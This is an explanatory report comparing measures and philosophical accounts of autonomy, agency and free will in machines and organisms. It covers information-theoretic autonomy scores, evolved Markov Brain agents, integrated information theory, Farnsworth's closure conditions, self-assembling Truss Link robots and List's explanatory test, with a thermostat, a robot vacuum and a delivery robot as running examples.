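Bertschinger and colleagues say that their measure works well only under certain conditions. One is that the system and its surroundings do not act "synergetically", and the toggle fails this condition. A random input decides whether the toggle changes state. Neither its present state nor the input alone gives any information about its next state, but together they determine it.

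Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, name exclusive-or as the standard example of such a case. They show that the total information about the next state can be split in two ways:

$$I(S_{\text{now}}, X; S_{\text{next}}) = I(S_{\text{next}}; X) + I(S_{\text{next}}; S_{\text{now}} \mid X)$$

$$I(S_{\text{now}}, X; S_{\text{next}}) = I(S_{\text{next}}; S_{\text{now}}) + I(S_{\text{next}}; X \mid S_{\text{now}})$$

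If $X$ is the toggle's current input, both lines equal 0 + 1, but the upper line assigns the whole bit to the state and the lower line assigns it to the input. The toggle's score of 1 therefore depends on a decision to credit the state with everything that the state and the input do jointly.

Another approach, partial information decomposition, separates what only the system contributes, what only the surroundings contribute, what both supply redundantly, and what they supply only in combination. The toggle's bit belongs entirely in the last category. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) used this approach to track how an agent's autonomy changes as it learns from rewards. One agent had to collect food in a grid world, and another had to learn to imitate a repeating sequence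 of actions.

A different problem arises when the system influences its surroundings. Suppose the delivery robot alternates between the park and the road, and each evening a board in the depot shows the next day's route. In one version, the dispatcher alternates the routes and the robot follows the board. In another, the robot alternates by itself and sends its plan to the board. Both versions produce identical records, and anyone who reads the board can predict the route without looking inside the robot. Its measured autonomy is therefore 0 in both, even though its own memory determines the route in the second.

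For a system that fully controls its surroundings, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the surroundings and using the plain mutual information between successive states. But this gives 1 bit in both versions if nobody knows which route came first. To tell the versions apart, someone has to change the board overnight and see whether the robot follows it. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal form of their measure for cases where the investigator knows how the system and its surroundings affect each other.

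The investigator must also decide where the machine ends. Krakauer and colleagues hope to find the boundaries of living individuals by enlarging a candidate system until further additions no longer make its own state a better predictor of its future. They want the method to allow for individuals such as ant colonies as well as single ants. However, they prove that neither the conditional measure nor the plain one can fall when the system grows. Two toggles in different cities, treated as one system, score 2 bits, although nothing connects them. A high score is therefore no evidence that the autonomy belongs to a single agent.

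The neuroscientist Anil Seth's measure, G-autonomy, is better suited to quantities that vary continuously, such as an animal's speed. It uses Granger causality. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) describes this as a statistical notion of causality from econometrics that has spread to many other fields, especially neuroscience. An investigator fits one equation that predicts a variable from the past of its surroundings, and a second that also uses the variable's own past. The more the variable's own past improves the predictions, the higher its G-autonomy. Seth tested the measure on a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy.

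The usual equations for G-autonomy are weighted sums of past values, so they miss some dependence on internal state. No weighted sum of the toggle's state and input predicts its next state better than guessing, so the toggle would have a G-autonomy of zero.

### Ninety-seven evolved automata

The candidate measures disagree even about a one-bit toggle, so it would help to compare them on machines that perform a task. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) did this with simulated agents that had evolved to follow a path. Each agent had a "Markov Brain", a small network of deterministic logic gates with four or five sensors, up to four hidden units (neither sensors nor motors) and three motor units. Mutation and selection shaped the wiring and the function of each gate, so agents from different runs could solve the same task with very different networks.

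An agent earned a reward for every location it visited along the path and lost a quarter of a point for every step off it. Symbols marked the places where the path turned left or right. In the easiest condition, the two symbols always had the same meaning. In a harder one, their meanings were assigned at random at the start of each trial, so the agent had to learn and remember them. The last condition had four symbols with shuffled meanings.

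Albantakis ran 50 independent evolutions in each condition and took one agent from the end of each run. Runs lasted 50,000 generations in the easiest condition and 150,000 in the others. She analysed the 97 agents that completed all the training paths. These agents also completed two paths they had not encountered during evolution.

| | Fixed symbols | Two shuffled symbols | Four shuffled symbols |
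|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that completed every path | 50 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Average number of connected hidden units | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Autonomy, given the last four sensor readings | near 0 | about 1 bit | about 1 bit |

She calculated the autonomy in the last row with the measure by Bertschinger and colleagues, but conditioned on the agents' sensor readings instead of their surroundings. With two shuffled symbols, the single bit is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means left in the current trial. This usually can't be worked out from the last four readings if the agent found out much earlier. With four symbols, none of the successful agents used both of the sensors needed to tell all four apart, and two of the 16 ignored the symbols completely, which may be why the score was no higher.

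Albantakis points out that the bit comes from the surroundings and might disappear if the calculation included more past readings, much as it does in the delay line. She warns that with a long enough history, the score may measure only random noise in the system's own units. But she does not dismiss memory, because it lets an agent respond to more than what is in front of it. An agent that remembers what a symbol means can also use that information at the right turn, which a delay line cannot do.

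The other measures agreed with this one to varying degrees:

- The plain mutual information between successive states correlated with it at 0.85. Because the agents were deterministic, the plain measure was almost the same thing as the entropy of their states (0.99), so it mainly reflected how many states they passed through and how evenly.
- A causal version, based on putting the agent into every possible state instead of only watching it at work, correlated with the observed version at 0.70. The observed version hardly varied among agents that had evolved for the same task, whereas the causal one varied a good deal.
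- The share of an agent's movements that its hidden units directly caused, rather than its sensors, did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy.

These measures can give very different results for the same agent. In one agent for the easiest task, hidden units caused a large share of the movements, but the agent scored low on the causal version of autonomy. Another agent for the same task showed the opposite pattern. Albantakis treats the measures as capturing different aspects of autonomy, which she calls self-determination, closure and agency. That may be right, but the correlations would also be low if some of the measures had little to do with autonomy. The experiment cannot rule this out because it has no independent standard to compare them with.

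### The same behaviour from different wiring

Albantakis argues that two systems with identical behaviour can have very different degrees of autonomy. For example, a toggle that starts at 0 can be built from a single cell that feeds its own content back into the calculation of its next state. An engineer can copy its behaviour without feedback by building a delay line of 100 cells, all initially 0, and adding a gate that outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s in the line is odd. Ignoring the time the gate takes, the output matches the toggle's for the first 100 inputs. After that, old inputs begin to drop off the end of the line, and the engineer would need more cells.

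A network in which signals only move forward, like this copy, is called a feed-forward network. Engineers call this way of making a copy unrolling. It can produce a feed-forward stand-in for any network that has feedback, for any fixed number of steps, though the copy may have to be enormous.

The autonomy score already distinguishes the two machines. After 100 inputs, an observer who knows only the latest input will give the toggle a score of 1 bit and the copy a score of 99 bits. In Albantakis's experiment, the observed score depended very little on an agent's particular network, perhaps because agents with at most four hidden units had no room to store so many old inputs.

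The clearest division between feedback and feed-forward networks comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Its central quantity, $\Phi$ (phi), indicates how much a system constrains itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Roughly, an investigator cuts the influence of one part of the system on another and calculates how much less the system's present state then implies about its previous and next states. $\Phi$ depends on the cut that makes the least difference. In a feed-forward network, later units have no influence on earlier ones, so there is always a cut that makes no difference, and $\Phi$ is 0. A larger network with feedback can have a positive $\Phi$ even if its unrolled copy behaves in exactly the same way. (The version that Albantakis used requires at least two units that influence each other, so a toggle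 with one cell would score 0 too.)

### Do conventional computers lack free will?

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues apply the theory to free will in *Only what exists can cause* (2022). In their view, something exists for itself only if its parts form an integrated whole, and only what exists in this way can truly cause anything. When a person makes a conscious decision, the integrated whole in the person's brain causes it, not the individual neurons. According to the theory, a conventional computer has no such whole of significant size because its circuits, though they contain feedback, break up into many small units that are barely integrated with one another. Even a computer that perfectly simulated a human brain would therefore contain nothing that exists for itself and could make the decision.

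The argument concerns hardware rather than software. If it is correct, moving a program from an ordinary processor to a machine with the right physical feedback could give free will to a system that lacked it, without changing its behaviour. Adding randomness can't satisfy the argument's condition, because a quantum random number generator would not integrate an ordinary computer's circuits.

Most objections are to the theory of consciousness on which the argument depends. Adrien Doerig and colleagues objected in 2019 that no experiment could confirm what the theory implies about unrolled copies, because scientists judge whether someone is conscious by reports and other behaviour, and a network with feedback and its unrolled copy would give the same reports. Defenders of the theory can reply that they test it on human brains, where other evidence suggests which regions matter, and then extend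 it to machines. This is a fair reply to the charge that the theory has no connection with evidence, but the argument about computers still depends on extending the theory to machines.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in 2014 by showing that a large enough flat grid of very simple logic gates would have more integrated information than a human brain, although it would do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious, which most people will find hard to believe. Integrated information would also be a strange basis for a test of agency, because the grid would have a lot of it without pursuing any goals or making any choices.

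Nobody can calculate $\Phi$ exactly for a large machine by comparing every way of cutting it in two, because just 100 units can be split this way in about $6 \times 10^{29}$ ways. Claims about whole computers rely instead on general arguments about their design.

Someone could accept the theory of consciousness and still reject the further claim about causes. A landslide can block a road without being an integrated whole. If a robot avoids the park because its memory contains a record of a fence, changing the record would change the route, so the record is a cause of the robot's behaviour in the ordinary sense. Tononi and colleagues need a special sense of "cause" to deny this, and research on whether machines control their actions may not need that sense.

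### Measuring the choice instead of the chooser

In *A Formal Model for Adaptive Free Choice in Complex Systems* (2020), the physicist Ian Durham assumes that some systems can choose and asks how free a particular choice is, without considering what happens inside the machine. He defines one quantity, $\zeta$, for the freedom of a single choice, and another, $Z$, which combines the freedom of many choices into a measure of free will.

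His example is a person looking for a snack in a refrigerator that contains carrots and peppers. With only carrots, the person would have hardly any choice. The person must also be able to take in the options in a finite time and have long enough to weigh them, or the result might be mere instinct. The options have to be distinct, so choosing between two nearly identical carrots is less free than choosing between a carrot and a pepper. Finally, the choice must reliably lead to the chosen result, because there would be little point in choosing if carrots often turned into peppers on the way out of the refrigerator.

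Durham therefore wants determinism, or something very close to it, between the choice and its outcome. He argues that this is compatible with randomness at the microscopic level. Large systems can behave very regularly even if their parts do not. If a system consists of 10 independent parts, each equally likely to end up in either of two states, the share in one state will typically differ from half by about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 parts, the typical difference is only 1.6 points.

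The model takes account of the options a machine faces, which the other measures miss, since a machine with a rich internal state might never encounter more than one option. The delivery robot faces two distinct routes at the fork, has time to compare them and nearly always ends up on the one it selects, so it easily meets Durham's conditions on the options and the outcome. He also requires that the options mean something to the agent, but his measure can't establish whether the robot meets that condition because he does not consider the nature of the system making the choice.

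## Farnsworth's robot and the requirement of self-maintenance

Durham's model leaves open what kind of system makes the choice. Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, starts with that question. He argues that nobody can tell whether an action came from inside an agent without first establishing where the agent ends. He uses the word "robot" for any system that processes information and can act independently in the physical world, so living things count as robots too. His conditions for free will are:

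- *A self.* The system must have organisational closure. Farnsworth calls such a system a "Kantian whole", after Immanuel Kant's definition of an organised whole.
- *Options.* More than one action must have a non-zero probability.
- *A self-model.* The system must calculate which future states its possible actions would lead to.
- *A goal from within.* It must choose among those futures by a goal of its own, because a random pick is not a choice.
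- *Nested levels.* For "deep" free will, it must also choose what to aim at, in the light of a higher goal.

Farnsworth applies these conditions to a bacterium. It also helps to try them on two household machines, a thermostat and a robot vacuum cleaner.

### A cell that makes its own membrane

In a Kantian whole, the existence of each part depends on the whole. Farnsworth explains this with autocatalytic sets, which are groups of chemicals that make one another. Some molecule in the set speeds up every reaction, and the reactions make everything in the set from "food" molecules that the surroundings supply. In a toy version, the foods are A and B:

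$$\text{A} + \text{B} \to \text{AB} \qquad (\text{BAB speeds this up})$$

$$\text{B} + \text{AB} \to \text{BAB} \qquad (\text{AB speeds this up})$$

If something destroys BAB as fast as it forms, AB production nearly stops. Once AB runs out, no more BAB can form.

In open water, these molecules would drift apart. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) therefore adds that an autocatalytic set needs a boundary to sustain itself. A bacterium makes its own boundary, a membrane that assembles from fatty molecules produced by its enzymes. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react, and the reactions produce more enzymes and more fatty molecules. If the supply of fatty molecules stops, the membrane eventually leaks, the enzymes scatter, and the chemistry that could have repaired the membrane stops.

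*Naturalizing relevance realization*, an article on how organisms differ from computers, points out that closure in this sense requires a flow of energy from outside rather than isolation, because an organism must constantly do work to repair and replace its parts.

A robot vacuum cleaner with a charging dock may look similarly self-sufficient, but it doesn't produce any of its own parts. When its battery runs low, it drives to the dock, charges and goes back to work. This is a small loop, since the robot has to charge in order to drive and drive in order to charge. But driving also wears out the wheels, brushes and battery, and the robot doesn't make new ones. A factory built the motors, programmers wrote the navigation software, and a power station supplies the dock's electricity.

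Farnsworth reaches the same verdict on the Mars Rover, which he regards as an extension of its makers, like a sophisticated hammer. He says the rover alone fails the closure condition, but the rover and its human design team together seem to meet it. The second claim is doubtful by his own definition, because the engineers would go on living if the rover broke down, so their existence doesn't depend on the larger whole.

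### Options, a self-model and a goal

Farnsworth borrows an argument from List to show that an agent can have options in a deterministic world. A description of an agent's state fits many exact physical states, and these can develop differently. For example, "battery half full, facing a chair leg" fits many arrangements of dust, wheel grip and electric charge. The vacuum cleaner might turn left from some and right from others, so the description leaves both turns open. But "the room is at about 19 degrees" also leaves open whether a thermostat will switch on the heating, so the condition excludes very little. Incompatibilists will also object that each exact state still allows only one outcome.

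Farnsworth also thinks that sensors help free an agent from the determinism of its environment. A receptor in a cell's membrane converts an outside cause into a signal, and the cell's own organisation then determines the response. But a thermostat's thermometer makes the same sort of conversion, and the temperature of the room still determines the reading. Sensors allow internal state to affect behaviour, but they don't interrupt the chain of causes.

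The self-model is a more demanding condition. Farnsworth sketches a "free-will machine" that repeats the following cycle:

1. One program represents the agent in its present surroundings and lists the responses it could make.
2. Another program computes the future state that would follow from each response.
3. A selector picks the future that best satisfies the goal.
4. The agent carries out the corresponding response, which changes its state and surroundings.

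A thermostat does none of this, since it only compares the temperature with a threshold. A robot vacuum would run a small version of the cycle if it estimated whether its battery would last for another room before choosing between that room and the dock. Farnsworth suspects that a single cell can't do this computation, though he says nobody has established this. The vacuum could therefore do better than a bacterium on this condition.

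Farnsworth proposes a test for identifying purposes from outside, which he compares to the Turing test. If an action repeatedly improves the actor's later functioning more than random actions would, it probably has a purpose. The robot's return to its dock passes easily. But passing shows only that the behaviour serves a goal, not where the goal came from, and he requires the goal to come from within.

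The vacuum cleaner got its goal from its manufacturer. The bacterium's goal, to survive and reproduce, came from natural selection, and the bacterium inherited it from its parent. Farnsworth accepts that the bacterium didn't choose this goal, but he counts it as internal because it exists in a structure that the cell itself builds and maintains. His distinction between the two goals thus depends on closure.

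### Levels of will

Farnsworth counts the nested levels of goals within an agent and calls the number "will-nestedness", or $N$. In the model he uses, the bacterium *E. coli* searches for food such as glucose by swimming in a steady direction while the concentration is below a threshold and tumbling for a set time once the concentration reaches it. The cell can pursue a higher concentration but can't choose how, because it inherited both the threshold and the tumbling time. Its $N$ is therefore 1. If it could adjust these settings according to a plan and a higher goal of its own, $N$ would be 2.

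His human example is a drinker who wants to finish a bottle of whisky but thinks of the consequences and resists the desire. Farnsworth believes that most or all vertebrates reach at least two levels, and presumes that humans have the most. Memory, the ability to select actions and a model of oneself make further levels possible. But the levels must end somewhere, and the highest goal always comes from chance, natural selection or design, so no agent, human or otherwise, has ultimate control over its will. Farnsworth concludes that free will is a matter of degree.

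The comparison below applies Farnsworth's rules to the three examples. He doesn't assess the two appliances himself, so the verdicts on them are this report's.

| Condition | Thermostat | Robot vacuum cleaner | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational closure | No | No | Yes |
| Options | Heating on or off | Many routes | Swimming or tumbling |
| Self-model | No | Possibly a simple one | Probably not |
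| Goal from within | No | No | Yes |
| Levels of will ($N$) | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1 |

The appliances have no $N$ because Farnsworth's earlier article counts $N$ only for Kantian wholes. Without that restriction, some appliances would outrank the bacterium. Suppose a vacuum cleaner initially returns to its dock at 20% charge, then learns from experience that 12% is enough to get it home. It has adjusted one of its own settings to serve a higher goal, cleaning as much floor as possible, which is roughly what Farnsworth requires for $N = 2$. He agrees that the computing is not very challenging for artificial machines and calls closure "the major hurdle not yet leapt".

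Farnsworth's 2018 article defines *agency* with practically the same five-part definition that his earlier article used for free will. A vacuum cleaner could be an agent without free will on the neutral definition of an agent, but Farnsworth's definitions rule out that combination, and the vacuum cleaner has neither agency nor free will.

### Norms that matter to the system

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives a related but less demanding definition, which covers only agency and has three conditions. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be an active source of its interaction with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that interaction according to its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail (normativity).

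Their examples show why they require all three conditions. A gas in a container has no individuality, because only the container holds it together. A cell may benefit when water passes through its membrane by osmosis, as may a kitten when its mother warms it, but neither is driving the exchange. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of a tremor, but the tremor doesn't serve any norm. A bacterium that swims towards food to keep its metabolism going meets all three conditions.

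Asymmetry is the hardest condition to state precisely. It can't simply mean that the agent supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Barandiaran and colleagues express it with three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. In the third, the agent can change some of these conditions, $p$, during a limited period $T$. For example, a diver on a cliff uses her muscles to go from standing on solid ground to free fall. Someone who slips off the same cliff falls in almost the same way but did not bring about the change. The researchers admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what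 counts as an ordinary variable, so two investigators could disagree about whether a system meets the requirement.

Their full definition also specifies what kind of system could meet all three conditions. It must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. The system must also adjust its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of these processes. Norms arise because some conditions keep the network going and others would end it. A bacterium can therefore fail at something, such as finding food, in a way that a planet following the law of gravity can't.

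Barandiaran and colleagues say that models which only optimise a function fixed from outside are not models of agency. On this view, the vacuum cleaner's cleaning doesn't count, because a clean floor does nothing to keep the machine running. Its docking is harder to dismiss, because driving and charging would each stop without the other, and returning to the dock maintains both. *Enacting Plant-Inspired Robotics*, which applies the same approach to robots, denies that typical robots are genuine agents but makes an exception for any robot whose responses arise from what it needs to survive.

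A defender of the definition could reply that this loop sustains very little of the vacuum cleaner. Its casing, motors and software stay intact when the battery is flat, and it will work again once someone carries it to the dock. This reply is reasonable, but it makes agency a matter of degree, because it depends on how much of a system is sustained by the system's own activity.

The processes also need not be chemical. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that a network of habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain itself in the required way. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that the three conditions don't mention life, and argues that this approach, unlike one based on intentions, can support treating groups and human-machine combinations as autonomous agents.

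### Does a goal of one's own require making one's own parts?

Farnsworth requires self-construction partly to answer Galen Strawson's argument that an ultimately responsible agent would have to have made itself. A bacterium physically makes itself, but with a structure and goal it inherited. This falls short of what Strawson demands, and Farnsworth concedes that no agent chooses its highest goal. But if an organism can have a goal of its own without choosing it, the fact that a robot didn't choose its goal isn't enough to disqualify the robot.

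Farnsworth wavers on whether the construction must be physical. In 2017, he wrote that material self-construction may not be essential to self-determination, as long as the organisation it embodies is present. In 2018, he discussed *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that can learn in simple ways and select among actions. He said that someone could hypothetically write down its whole behavioural system as an algorithm and build it into electronic circuits, which would then embody the same information as the living cell's molecules. The electronic *Stentor* would not make its own transistors, but Farnsworth identifies an organism with the information it embodies rather than its material, so it is hard to explain why the copy should lack the original's goals.

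Dependence on medical devices gives a similar reason for doubt. Suppose surgeons replaced a woman's failing organs one by one with factory-made devices that needed regular servicing. She would become more dependent on technicians, but her wish to see her daughter again would still be hers. Farnsworth could answer that she acquired her wishes as a living being, whereas a factory-built machine never had anything at stake. This is a better argument for his view, because self-maintenance explains how goals could arise without anyone supplying them. A bacterium that doesn't find food will die, so it has a goal that no designer gave it. But this explanation shows only one way a system can come to have goals and doesn't rule out others. Whether goals that humans supply can become a machine's own is a separate dispute.

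Self-maintenance also isn't enough. Farnsworth's 2018 article gives a whirlpool as the usual example of organisational closure, because its form results from the interactions of its own parts. A candle flame does more, since it keeps itself hot enough to burn by vaporising wax and drawing in fresh oxygen, as *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* describes. Neither compares possible actions or chooses between them. Unlike both, a cell makes its own components, which is why many biologists use a stricter notion, *autopoiesis*, or self-production. Farnsworth suggests that this may be too strict a requirement for autonomy, since so far only living things are known to meet it.

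No organism is completely self-sufficient either. Humans can't make vitamin C and must get it from food, and animals in general live on substances made by other organisms. A cell in an animal's body maintains itself, but signals from the rest of the body also regulate it. Farnsworth therefore allows that autonomy can be partial and says that an adequate theory must measure its degree.

The chemical definition of closure takes the list of food molecules as given, and the longer the list, the less a system has to make for itself. An animal that finds amino acids in its food doesn't have to make them from simpler substances, and a robot that finds finished batteries and motors only has to install them. There is no obvious point between these cases at which a system's goals would stop being its own.

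### Can engineers design closure?

Some theorists think that no machine could have the closure of an organism. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a review of the field, presents Robert Rosen's view that every functional component of an organism is the product of another component. Rosen's theory implies that organisms, unlike machines, are not computable. But people might still be able to build a living cell even if no program could fully capture it. An engineer can assemble a physical system without simulating it, and once it is running, its parts can maintain one another whether or not it had a designer. Barandiaran and colleagues mention that researchers have already made simple cell-like systems in the laboratory.

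Larger machines can gather energy more easily than they can make their own parts. NASA's Opportunity rover ran on solar power on Mars for more than fourteen years, but it could not have made a replacement wheel.

In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), the engineers Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues address how robots can obtain parts. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. In a Columbia Engineering statement about it, Philippe Wyder says that truly autonomous robots must also "physically sustain themselves". The researchers set two rules for robot metabolism. A robot must grow without physical help from anything except robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts.

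The basic module, the Truss Link, is a bar that can extend from 28 to 43 cm and has magnetic connectors at both ends. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape and then folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66.5% faster on a ten-degree slope.

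Another experiment tested whether a robot could replace a part. A program in each link makes it contract and let go when its battery runs too low. A tetrahedron with a walking stick attached itself to a fresh link and dropped the "dead" one, which rolled down the slope. The robot then toppled twice to get into position, picked up the replacement and walked on.

The robot has a limited form of self-maintenance, since its structure survives the loss of a part by taking in another. However, it does not make its own links the way a cell makes its own enzymes. The links arrive complete, with charged batteries but no circuit for recharging themselves, and each contains more than $200 worth of materials.

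The robot also didn't decide what to do. In all the physical experiments, a human operator controlled the links from a keyboard, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. Although the links supplied the force, the goal came from the operator, so the robot satisfied neither Farnsworth's requirement of an internal goal nor the normativity condition. It also had no model of itself that it could use to compare possible futures.

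Assembly was difficult even with an operator. Wyder and colleagues adjusted the surroundings over 37 attempts at folding the flat shape into a tetrahedron, and the operator first succeeded on the sixth try after the last adjustment. They also ran 2,000 20-minute simulations in which the links received random commands. The flat shape formed in 44.3% of the runs, but a tetrahedron never did. They infer from the operator's success that random movements would eventually produce one and that the links could therefore "grow" on their own. The experiment makes it plausible that this could happen but doesn't show how long it would take.

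Wyder and colleagues plan to develop controllers that would let the links respond to sensors and assemble themselves without an operator. A robot that used such a controller to replace its failing links would regulate its own upkeep, and so come much closer to meeting the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues. It would meet Farnsworth's closure condition only if factory-made links count as food.

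## A thermostat, a chess program and the test of indispensable explanation

List doesn't impose Farnsworth's closure condition, which excludes practically every existing machine. He thinks that whether a machine has free will depends on how we can best explain what it does, and he considers free will in artificial systems less far-fetched than it sounds. He doesn't require the machine's algorithms to be random or its behavior to be unpredictable. For example, friends who know that he prefers not to drink alcohol can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he still makes the choice himself.

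### Three conditions for free will

By List's definition, an entity has free will if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency.* It acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent a state to bring about or rank several such states.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and other intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

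List wants a definition that courts could use. Judges treat a planned crime as an exercise of free will, but not harm that someone causes while sleepwalking. They don't ask whether the defendant could have broken the laws of nature or had controlled everything that formed his character.

A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without that state, the person would not have acted in this way.
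2. With that state, the person would also have acted in this way in other, similar circumstances.

List's example is a committee member who raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. The delivery robot's record of the fence in the park passes the same test. Without the record, the robot would have gone through the park, and as long as it had the record, it would have taken the road even on a wetter day or with a heavier parcel. The record is therefore a difference-making cause, but the exact voltages in the memory chip are not. Slightly different voltages would still have encoded the same record, and the robot would still have taken the road.

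To find out whether a machine meets the conditions, List uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining or predicting what a system does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For Dennett, any system we can usefully predict this way is by definition an intentional system. List also allows a more realist view, on which the success of such explanations is only evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

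He argues that these explanations assume alternative possibilities. A political scientist who explains a vote by the voter's preferences assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them and picked one. In *Decision theory presupposes free will*, List (2024) makes the same argument about decision theory. List argues that the theory's models of choice would need an implausible reinterpretation if nobody had any options.

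### Open options in a deterministic machine

List argues that a deterministic machine can have alternatives because what is possible depends on the level of description, an argument Farnsworth borrowed from him. A micro-state specifies every operation in the machine's circuits, while a macro-state specifies only what matters to an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals. Many micro-states can belong to the same macro-state.

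Suppose the robot estimates how many minutes each route will take, to two decimal places, and always picks the quicker one. Someone who explains its behaviour might say only that it has to deliver the parcel quickly and believes that both routes take about ten minutes. At least two micro-states fit this description:

| Micro-state | Estimate for the park | Estimate for the road | Macro-state now | Macro-state next |
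|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.98 | 10.03 | Believes both take about ten minutes | On its way through the park |
| B | 10.03 | 9.98 | Believes both take about ten minutes | On its way along the road |

Each micro-state leads to only one result, but the macro-state can lead to either. If $\sigma(s)$ is the macro-state to which the micro-state $s$ belongs, the actions open to the robot in macro-state $M$ with input $x$ are

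$$\{\, g(s,x) : \sigma(s) = M \,\}$$

This set contains both routes, but for micro-state A alone it would contain only the park route. List concludes that a machine can be deterministic at the level of its circuits but indeterministic at the level of agency, and that only the level of agency matters for free will.

Almost any vague description leaves several outcomes open, but List can exclude most of these cases because he counts only the options that appear in the best explanation of the system as an agent. Whether those options are real is a harder question. *Once more* (2019), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True about an earlier article by List, complains that he doesn't make clear what an "agential state" is. It takes List to mean that an agent could choose differently under identical conditions. That claim is true only if "identical conditions" means the same macro-state. Micro-state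 A still allows only one route, so incompatibilists can object to List as they can to Farnsworth.

List denies that the lowest level of description is more real than the others. Nautilus' *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* reports his argument that sceptics look for the causes of our actions in the basic laws of physics, where the concept of a cause doesn't exist. This may persuade people who already think that psychological explanations describe something real. But the robot still faces a version of the luck problem, even though its program contains no chance. A difference of a twentieth of a minute decides the route, and that difference doesn't appear in the macro-state, so nothing at the level of agency explains why the robot took the park rather than the road.

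The example also shows that openness and control can't apply to the same state at the same moment. The robot's belief that both routes take about ten minutes isn't the difference-making cause of its going through the park, since it could have the same belief and take the road. An intention to go through the park could be that cause, but once the robot forms it, the robot's macro-state no longer leaves the road open.

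Whether behaviour is open at the level of agency also depends on the facts. In *Free Will Is Real*, the science journalist John Horgan quotes List as saying that there is so far no support for a deterministic picture of psychology. That may be right about people, but engineers sometimes know that a machine always takes the option it ranks highest. If the robot believes the park takes eight minutes and the road twelve, even its macro-state allows only one action.

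List's treatment of Martin Luther suggests how he would respond. Luther allegedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church, and Dennett concluded that free will doesn't need alternatives. List thinks Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values. In the same way, the road might remain an option that the robot rejects. But if the macro-state includes the robot's estimates and its rule for choosing, taking the road is no longer possible relative to that state. Calling the road an option is then closer to the conditional reading of "could have done otherwise".

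### From indispensable explanations to good ones

List changed his standard for attributing free will between drafts. In the late 2024 draft, he attributes it to a machine only if it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view the machine as an agent with options and control. He defends human free will in a similar way in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. The March 2025 version requires only "good explanatory reasons" for viewing a machine this way, and the abstract of the final preprint, which List posted in August 2025, keeps the new wording.

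The change matters for machines that engineers can explain in more than one way. Suppose they could take a week to trace any of the robot's decisions through its code, or a minute to explain it by the robot's beliefs. Explaining the decision by beliefs wouldn't be indispensable, but they would have a good reason to do it. A strict standard of indispensability might also disqualify people, if neuroscientists learned to explain every human action without mentioning beliefs. The newer standard avoids this problem but is less definite. List mentions that one explanation can be more empirically adequate, more informative or more parsimonious than another, but he doesn't say how to weigh these advantages.

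Both versions deny free will to a thermostat. We can describe it as an agent that "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating. We can equally well describe it as a switch that closes below a certain temperature, so we don't need to mention beliefs at all. (Lloyd's reason was different: a thermostat is too simple to simulate itself.)

List reaches the same verdict on a chess program that considers every legal move and picks the one that scores highest on some formula. He says we could also describe the program without the language of choice, as a fixed rule that turns each position on the board into the next, with no reference to an agent or options. He thinks attributing free will to the program would credit it with richer abilities than it plausibly has.

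List's argument is less convincing for the chess program than for the thermostat. "Close the switch below 19 degrees" is a complete rule for the thermostat. To state the chess program's rule, we have to use the formula that expresses its goal or give a move for every possible position. List acknowledges this objection in a footnote. He could reply that the program's code, including the formula, is a good mechanical explanation, but the same reply would apply to much more complicated machines, since engineers have their code too.

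List allows that ascribing free will might be warranted for an AI system so complex that non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible. One objection is that the need for beliefs and desires reflects only the observer's ignorance. A neighbour may have to explain the delivery robot by its goals because he can't read its code, while its engineers can explain it without them. If practical infeasibility were enough for free will, the robot could lose its free will when the company bought a faster computer. The test would then have the same weakness as the unpredictability test that List rejects.

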